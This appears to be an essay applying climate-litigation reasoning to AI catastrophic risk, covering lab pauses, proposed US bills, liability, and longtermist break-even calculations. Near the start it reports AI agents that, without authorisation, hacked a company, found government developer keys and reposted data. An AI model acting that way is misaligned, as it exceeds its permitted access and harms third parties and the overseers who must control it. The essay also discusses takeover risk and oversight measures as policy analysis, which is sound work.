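These questions can be applied to real decisions from the autumn of 2026. On 30 November Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anthropic's rival OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in late September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet,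 according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Members of Congress have proposed three bills to regulate the most advanced systems, but none is law.

### Evidence that others can check

Under the collider order, someone who warns of a disaster must explain how it would happen before its size counts. Warnings about AI meet that condition more easily than the collider complaint did. A system might pursue a goal its makers did not intend, break into other computers and work faster than its overseers can follow. Companies have already seen parts of this happen. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI agents had also found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education. Others had taken public information from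 the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to.

These incidents are evidence that safeguards fail, but they fall far short of a catastrophe. A coalition argued in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), that the summer's events and whistleblowers' accounts should make "plausibly existential risks" clear. The incidents cannot establish that much. A court would have to rely on experts for the larger claim, and they disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, but that many others are sceptical.

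The German judges held that the state must take precautions if experts are seriously discussing a way the disaster could happen. AI risk clearly meets that condition, even though the experts disagree. But their disagreement leaves a court with no basis for saying how strict the precautions must be.

Judges in climate cases had better scientific evidence than judges would have in a case about AI risk. The IPCC has published assessments since 1990, and its scientists can relate tonnes of CO2 to degrees of warming. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its second edition, published in February 2026, before the summer's incidents, describes wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. Nobody has a formula that relates an amount of AI development to a probability of disaster.

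Companies also hold much of the evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain advanced training runs. The company hopes these documents will one day amount to safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other dangerous industries, but admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. That difficulty is a reason to demand the documents early, because a regulator cannot check a danger that only the developer has studied.

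### A goal, and a unit to measure it in

The climate judges checked whether national policy was consistent with temperature limits that governments had already accepted, so they did not have to set their own. Governments have accepted no such limit for AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" but does not say how small. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

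Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, committing to outside testing "where appropriate" and to shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that neither the United States nor China signed it (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). A judge would find little in the Call that France could breach.

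A limit also needs a unit, and people who want to slow AI down disagree about which to use. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a set level of capability. But the group would do this by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, as its member Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei would rather block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of training, with inspections because neither side trusts the other.

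Computing power is the easiest of these to count, but what a unit of it can achieve changes over time. A tonne of CO2 warms the planet by about the same amount whether someone emits it in 2026 or in 2036. Suppose a law caps the computing power for one training run, and every year better methods double what each unit achieves. After three years, a run at the cap would achieve as much as a run eight times that size would today. Capability is more closely tied to the danger, but developers can measure it only by testing a model that already exists. So nobody can draw up the table that the German judges relied on, with a total, the amount used and the remainder.

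A court could still do what the European judges did in *KlimaSeniorinnen* and require the state to choose a measure, publish figures and keep to them. One of the American bills, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes close to this. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to build them. A company could choose its limits as Switzerland chose its total, by adding up what its existing plans would produce. The limits would then stop it from exceeding those plans but could not show whether the plans were safe.

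### Racing towards an emergency stop

The closest parallel with *Neubauer* is the need for time to prepare. The complainants in that case feared an "emergency stop" after 2030, and a race to build stronger AI could also force an emergency stop on later generations.

Suppose companies automate AI research before anyone can verify what a rival is training, and then a serious warning sign appears. A government that had prepared could hold back one kind of training or make companies wait longer between models, but without that preparation its only option would be to order every large data centre to stop. If hospitals, banks and power grids had come to depend on the same data centres, that order might itself kill people.

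In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made a related argument in *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately. Mowshowitz supports them in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He expects that without early groundwork, countries will either fail to coordinate or have to do so through "much worse mechanisms".

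The parallel is weaker in one respect, because emissions can only shrink a carbon budget, while AI research may also give later people more options. Companies hope to use AI to speed up safety research. The German judges did not rely on a similar hope that later generations would remove CO2 from the air. Lifland calls the companies' plans "nebulous" and doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans). A government that followed the judges would count safety methods that already work and give little credit to methods that AI might discover.

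Anthropic's delay bought very little time by this standard. Lifland's group estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so most of the progress does too. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to begin with. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of such waits on the arrival of superintelligence. The table sets their figures beside Lifland's:

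| Waiting period after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the ranges around his medians are wide. But the reason the effects are small does not depend on the model. While a new system is delayed, researchers keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

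That comparison is a little unfair, because the six-week delay was mainly meant to meet a higher standard of security and alignment, which is worth doing whenever the model arrives. But in his September essay Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", and Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would not do that.

The remedy in Germany was a timetable that people could plan around. Of the companies' measures, only the 14-day wait resembles such a timetable, because everyone knows in advance when it applies, though Anthropic can end the experiment at any time. Amodei announced the six-week delay after it had begun. OpenAI's September pause was a small emergency stop, in which the company halted training after a model did something unexpected. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to "hit pause" again.

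OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access and says it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Stopping a job faster is useful in an accident, but it doesn't give people time to prepare.

A law could set a timetable for AI by tying each step to a test result. Calendar years would not work, because nobody knows when a given capability will arrive. For example, the law might require a 90-day wait once a model can do a week of a research engineer's work unaided, and an outside review before further training once it can design its own successor. Companies and investors would then know the consequences of each stage before reaching it.

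The SAFE AI Act puts its steps in the wrong order. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is a reasonable time for writing technical standards if the sceptics are right, but the standards could come too late if Christiano is right.

Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described the emergency power as meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Requiring immediate danger is as poorly suited to AI as it was to the Swiss reactors.

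### "Others will do it anyway"

Dutch and German judges rejected the excuse that other countries would keep emitting, because every tonne avoided helps regardless. The benefits of restraint in AI development do not add up in that way. If one company refuses to build a dangerous system and a rival builds it three months later, the refusal has only delayed the system by three months.

Amodei also makes a stronger argument, that restraint by careful developers could make things worse. He thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". No climate judge had to consider whether a country's emissions cuts might give someone more reckless control of the atmosphere.

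Still, the argument only limits how long a country should wait. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that long. If President Trump was right when he said in September that "we're leading China by a lot," the country has more time for precautions. Competition among American companies gives the government even less excuse not to wait, since Congress could impose the same rules on all of them at once.

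The German judges also drew a duty to negotiate from the fact that no country can stop climate change alone. The AI companies' employees asked the US government to support an international effort, and Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers. Lifland would go much further. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard for an international deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Under *Neubauer*, by contrast, the state must keep cutting emissions even if the talks fail. Lifland's exception makes sense when coming second may be dangerous, but any government could abuse it by declaring the talks hopeless before they start.

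### Who decides, and who can be sued

No public body decided how long Anthropic's delay or OpenAI's pause would last. OpenAI has since brought in outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication that the company describes in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This should improve the evidence, but the assessors do not answer to the public. The three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain:

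| Bill | Who would test models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, possible bounds on the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block, but no binding federal standards |

*Neubauer* requires parliament to set the important amounts itself or give the government criteria for setting them. The SAFE AI Act would apparently let CAISI decide the size of any bounds. *Kalkar* is probably the better guide for AI. The judges there accepted open wording because fixed safety figures would soon fall behind the science. But open wording makes it more important that people can challenge the regulator's decisions. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret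 judgments. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he still trusts the government more than companies judging their own products.

Companies will also try to influence these laws. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

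Constitutions and human rights treaties mainly bind states, so a claim modelled on *Neubauer* would accuse a government of failing to regulate AI companies. The law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction. The argument for a duty to do something is plausible, since European judges have already held that states must protect people from dangers decades away. But a government could reply that voluntary agreements with companies are enough, and that reply would be hard to defeat because courts give states leeway in choosing measures.

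Claimants can sue companies directly under tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so it has little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than that, and after an extinction nobody could sue. To address this, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse.

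Suppose one kind of carelessness leads to 100 small incidents for every disaster costing $1 trillion. To make companies face the full cost before a disaster happens, courts would have to add $10 billion to the award for each small incident. The added damages for an incident like the Hugging Face attack could be a real deterrent. However, a jury would have to guess the ratio of small incidents to disasters, which determines almost the whole award.

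Amodei wants regulation to leave existing tort law intact. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI statute should not protect them from liability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September, which would also have imposed a duty of care but would have overridden state AI laws. The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act goes further on liability and would hold developers responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That seems the better rule while companies are still working out what reasonable care means.

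### Who waits for the cures?

Under climate policy, living people give up something so that later people suffer less. Slowing AI could also deprive later people of something. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

A temporary delay to AI would mostly harm people alive now. If a cure arrives in 2036 instead of 2035, the people who die of the disease in between suffer nearly all of the harm, and almost everyone born later has the cure either way. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would harm both people alive now and everyone who might have come after them. Later generations would lose a great deal from a delay only if it became permanent, or if AI would have prevented some other disaster in the meantime, such as a pandemic.

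Proportionality requires a government to choose, among equally effective measures, the one that burdens patients least. Scher and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available, which is milder than a general ban because laboratories could go on searching for drugs with existing models. If a patient's best hope is a more capable model that nobody has yet shown to be safe, no milder measure can spare her the delay, and the government has to decide whether the reduction in risk justifies her loss.

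## When do the courts' approach and longtermism disagree about AI?

Precautions against an AI catastrophe can delay cures, and some patients will die waiting. Whether the lower risk justifies those deaths depends partly on whose lives a government counts. Longtermists count everyone who may ever live, while the state's duty to protect covers at least the people alive now. Judges do not add up lives, but doing so for living people alone gives a rough idea of how much precaution that duty could support without considering future generations.

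### One year's delay

Suppose a government can delay the most advanced AI systems by a year. All the inputs here are assumptions:

- The delay costs the equivalent of a million lives, because cures and other benefits arrive a year later.
- Extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people now alive.
- If humanity survives, 10^14 people will live later, the cautious figure that Greaves and MacAskill use.

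The delay breaks even when the lives it saves on average equal the lives it costs:

living people only: 1 million / 8.2 billion = 0.012 percentage points, or 1 in 8,200

with later people: 1 million / 10^14 = 1 in 100 million

The two calculations give different answers only if the delay cuts the chance of extinction by between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 8,200. Both favour the delay if the cut is larger, and both count against it if the cut is smaller.

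People can easily disagree about how many deaths the delay would cause. About 62 million people die each year. If an AI system could prevent nearly all of those deaths, about that many people would die because of each year of delay. If AI only sped up a few treatments, the number might be 100,000.

| Lives lost to a year's delay | Break-even cut, living people only | Break-even cut with 10^14 later people |
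|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 100 million |
| 62 million | 1 in 130 | 1 in 1.6 million |

Discounting has little effect on the calculation for living people. A death 20 years from now counts for 0.67 of a death today at a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, and for 0.26 at 7 per cent. So if the disaster is 20 years away, the break-even cut rises from 0.012 percentage points to 0.018 at the lower rate and 0.047 at the higher.

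Discounting greatly shrinks the longtermist sum. Spread evenly over a million years, 10^14 lives come to 100 million a year, and discounted at 2 per cent a year they are worth about 5 billion lives today. The two break-even cuts would then differ by less than a factor of two. So the two approaches disagree almost entirely because longtermism doesn't discount lives for coming later, and that position is easier to defend than discounting.

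How much a year's delay must achieve also depends on how large the danger was to begin with:

| Chance of extinction without the delay | Share the delay must remove, living people only | Share it must remove with 10^14 later people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 part in 820 | 1 part in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 part in 82 | 1 part in 1 million |
| 0.1% | about an eighth | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | more than all of it | 1 part in 10,000 |

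Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 per cent or more hardly needs to consider future generations to justify a year's delay, provided that the delay makes AI even slightly safer. At 0.1 per cent, which Greaves and MacAskill treat as a minimum, the delay would have to remove an eighth of the risk to be justified without counting future generations, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that it would.

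In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models danger as coming both from running the current AI system and from building a stronger one. A year's pause removes only the danger from building, and only while it lasts, so it protects future people mainly if researchers use the time to learn how to make later systems safer.

Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. A company could reduce that to 8 per cent by first spending all its computing power on safety, then following its original path up to a year late. But this depends on how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep the danger near 1 per cent a month without delaying AI by more than a year. Nobody has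 measured that productivity, and the 75 per cent is one group's judgment, so the model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding how long to wait.

### How far present lives go

Other researchers have reached strong conclusions without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation then takes four steps:

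1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 per cent for ten years, the benefit is still $646 billion.

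About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction in risk of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The calculation depends on the package cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They would spend most of the money on pandemic defences and at most about $10 billion on AI safety and governance. By their most cautious figures, the AI spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

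Shulman and Thornley think longtermism asks too much of governments. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme costs for tiny cuts in risk. It might build sealed colonies underground, pay researchers large salaries to work on something else, or cut pensions and medical care. Voters would not keep such a government in office. They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the most effective measures, and each further measure has less danger left to remove.

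In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches much larger figures. He begins with the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its yearly output in response to a 0.3 per cent risk of death. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than yearly US output per person.

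In his main scenario, AI carries a one-time 1 per cent risk of causing extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. People who care only about themselves should then spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67 per cent. In America that is more than $4 trillion a year, about a hundred times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package.

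Jones also ran the model ten million times with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. He then added a future generation as large as the present one, and counted each of its lives as worth twice the remaining life of an average American today. The average rose to 18.4 per cent, and the share of runs where the best amount was zero fell from 33 to 15 per cent. In roughly one run in six, then, spending was worthwhile only when the model counted future people.

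His model shows that ordinary values for human life can easily justify spending large sums on safety, but it doesn't show that safety researchers could use $4 trillion a year well. A government could start with far less and increase the budget as it learned what works.

### When present lives favour speed

Spending money on safety leaves people alive today somewhat less comfortable, but some of them may die because of a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) shows that considering only people alive today can therefore favour building dangerous systems soon. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

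In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and people can expect to live about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Building it now rather than never lengthens the average life if

(1 − chance of disaster) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any chance of disaster below 97 per cent. If success adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33 per cent.

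These limits depend on there being only two options. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these waits, with no discounting:

| Chance of disaster at the start | Research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Research cuts the risk by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 5% | none | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
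| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Some of the waits are short because the model simplifies by giving everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 years left. Only about 1 person in 130 actually dies each year, because most people alive are not old, so the model makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it is. With the actual death rate, the wait in the 20 per cent case with slow research grows from 8 months to roughly a decade. Even with that rate, a year's wait at a 5 per cent risk with slow research would cause more deaths among living people than it prevented.

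Bostrom thinks safety research will move fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so his more detailed models often favour reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into military programmes or to less cooperative states. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent". The criticism is fair where the model favours launching at once despite a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone, but less fair where it favours a long pause.

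Bostrom's result widens the disagreement. If the delayed benefit is as large as he assumes, someone who counts only the living would reject many delays that a longtermist would accept. He leaves future generations for later work, but notes his earlier finding that very long delays could be best if they made humanity's survival more likely. Jones (2024) had also found that people might accept large risks if AI reduced mortality. In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model and found that the case for accepting such risks weakens when society can pause to work on safety or grow richer without AI.

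### What the sums leave open

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, but his patient agrees to the operation, while superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at once. A woman of eighty with cancer might accept a 20 per cent risk of death for a cure. A healthy girl of ten would do better to wait, but she has no way to refuse. Averaging their life expectancies treats the woman's gain as justifying the girl's loss.

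Judges have reason to resist deciding by average outcomes alone. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the military shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because the law treated the passengers as mere objects. That law authorised deliberate killing, which is worse than imposing a risk. States also permit risky things such as cars without asking each person. Still, a licence for an AI system that might kill everyone needs a better justification than a higher average outcome.

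The same concern also protects patients. Even if a year's delay saves more lives than it loses, it may let a million people die who would otherwise have lived, to cut everyone's risk by 1 in 8,200. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from faster AI development, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst off has a reason to move quickly.

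The American asbestos rulings required separate lawyers for present and future claimants. To handle this conflict, a government deciding on a delay could likewise give patients and young people separate representatives. It could also spend part of its AI safety budget on existing treatments. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 a life for malaria nets, saving a million people would cost $4 billion, if the price held on that scale. That would not help the patients who lost their chance of a cure, but it would offset the total loss of life.

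A court would also ask for the evidence behind each number. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes dangers whose likelihood is unclear from those whose existence scientists dispute, and puts extinction through AI in the second group. When the danger itself is disputed, the break-even figure is most useful for questioning the people who propose or oppose a delay. They would have to explain why a year of research would remove an eighth of the danger, or 1/82 of it, and name the tests that would show whether it had.

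Bostrom reaches a similar position when he assumes that people can test a system before using it. The best plan is then a rule that allows the launch if tests go well and postpones it if they go badly, which he says works only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. The German judges' demand that parliament keep revising its climate targets follows the same logic.

Neither sum determines who should make the choice. A company that hopes to profit from a launch is badly placed to consent on behalf of 8.2 billion people. A parliament has a better claim, as the *Kalkar* judges held when they let lawmakers accept the remaining risk of nuclear power. But a national parliament answers to its own voters, and an AI catastrophe would also kill people abroad. Its voters might also choose a gamble that suits them but could end everyone else's future, which is a reason not to decide the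 question by their interests alone.

### When nobody is left to complain

A judge who looked only for unfair sharing between generations would find a wrong in an AI disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity, but not in a worse one that killed everyone. The 82 million survivors of the first disaster would inherit ruined cities and very few doctors, and their descendants could say that an earlier generation had left them a grossly unfair burden. If everyone died, there would be no later generation to make that complaint.

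This gap is serious because, by the cautious longtermist estimate, people alive today are less than one ten-thousandth of those whose lives are at stake. The courts' test of whether a decision uses up later people's options does not close the gap, because after extinction there would be no later people to have options.

Many people, not only longtermists, see a difference between extinction and a disaster that kills almost everyone, though mostly after someone has drawn their attention to it. The law of fair shares leaves this difference out. Shulman and Thornley report a survey in which 23 per cent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with such a disaster. The share rose to 50 per cent when researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when people were also asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

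In practice, the duty to protect living people removes much of the disagreement. Eight billion deaths are already the largest harm a court could consider. If someone can coherently explain a danger, the sliding scale in the German collider order can justify precautions even when the risk is well below 1 in 8,200, the level at which expected lives saved and lost among living people are equal. This is because the order does not require the lives saved to outnumber the lives lost. But courts leave governments wide leeway in choosing measures, and if Bostrom is right about the medical benefits, a government could argue that moving fast protects the living best.

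Living people also lose more through extinction than through the same number of separate deaths. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the two in an economic model. Having children can partly make up for a person's own death if she cares about her descendants, but nothing makes up for human extinction. Someone who would die for her daughter has a strong interest in her daughter's survival, and a court that protects the living could take that interest into account.

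Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who take the danger of extinction seriously will invest less in preventing it. In their model, a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to be around to benefit from anything they postpone. But the model holds that risk constant, whereas prevention is meant to lower it. Safety work that succeeds also makes every other long-term plan more worthwhile.

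Another reply is that Article 20a of Germany's Basic Law obliges the state to preserve the conditions of life, and the state can breach this duty even if no victim remains. Read literally, though, the article protects the natural foundations of life, which an engineered virus could leave intact while killing every human being. The state's responsibility toward future generations under the article might also apply only if those generations come to exist, just as parents owe a great deal to any children they have but have no duty to have children.

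The comparison with parents is limited, because a couple who remain childless decide for themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe would take the choice away from everyone. It would also be strange if a constitution required the state to keep groundwater clean for people in 2400 but let it risk there being no people then. It is therefore reasonable to read the duty as including humanity's survival, but no court has yet had to decide this.

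Judge Staton's dissent in *Juliana*, which relied on the nation's survival rather than on fair shares, comes closest to such a duty. According to the legal news site Law & Crime, she wrote that when a nation's survival is at stake, "even a partial and temporary reprieve would constitute meaningful redress". On that view, a court could value a year's delay even if the danger remained. But her principle protects one nation from wilful destruction by its own government, and an official who gambles in the hope of curing cancer is not destroying anything wilfully.

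Criminal law has the same difficulty with timing. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests that human extinction by AI would likely qualify as a crime against humanity, but no prosecutor or court would remain afterwards. To be useful, the law would have to punish people for recklessly creating the danger, as it punishes drunk drivers who hit no one.

Courts and longtermists disagree most about measures that help almost no one alive today. A sealed refuge for a few thousand people would barely change anyone's chance of surviving a catastrophe, but it might allow humanity to recover. A longtermist would pay a great deal for it. A court applying the duty to protect would have no grounds to order it, because the same money could protect far more living people in other ways. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide, by counting what they are willing to pay for the sake of later generations.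 If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.
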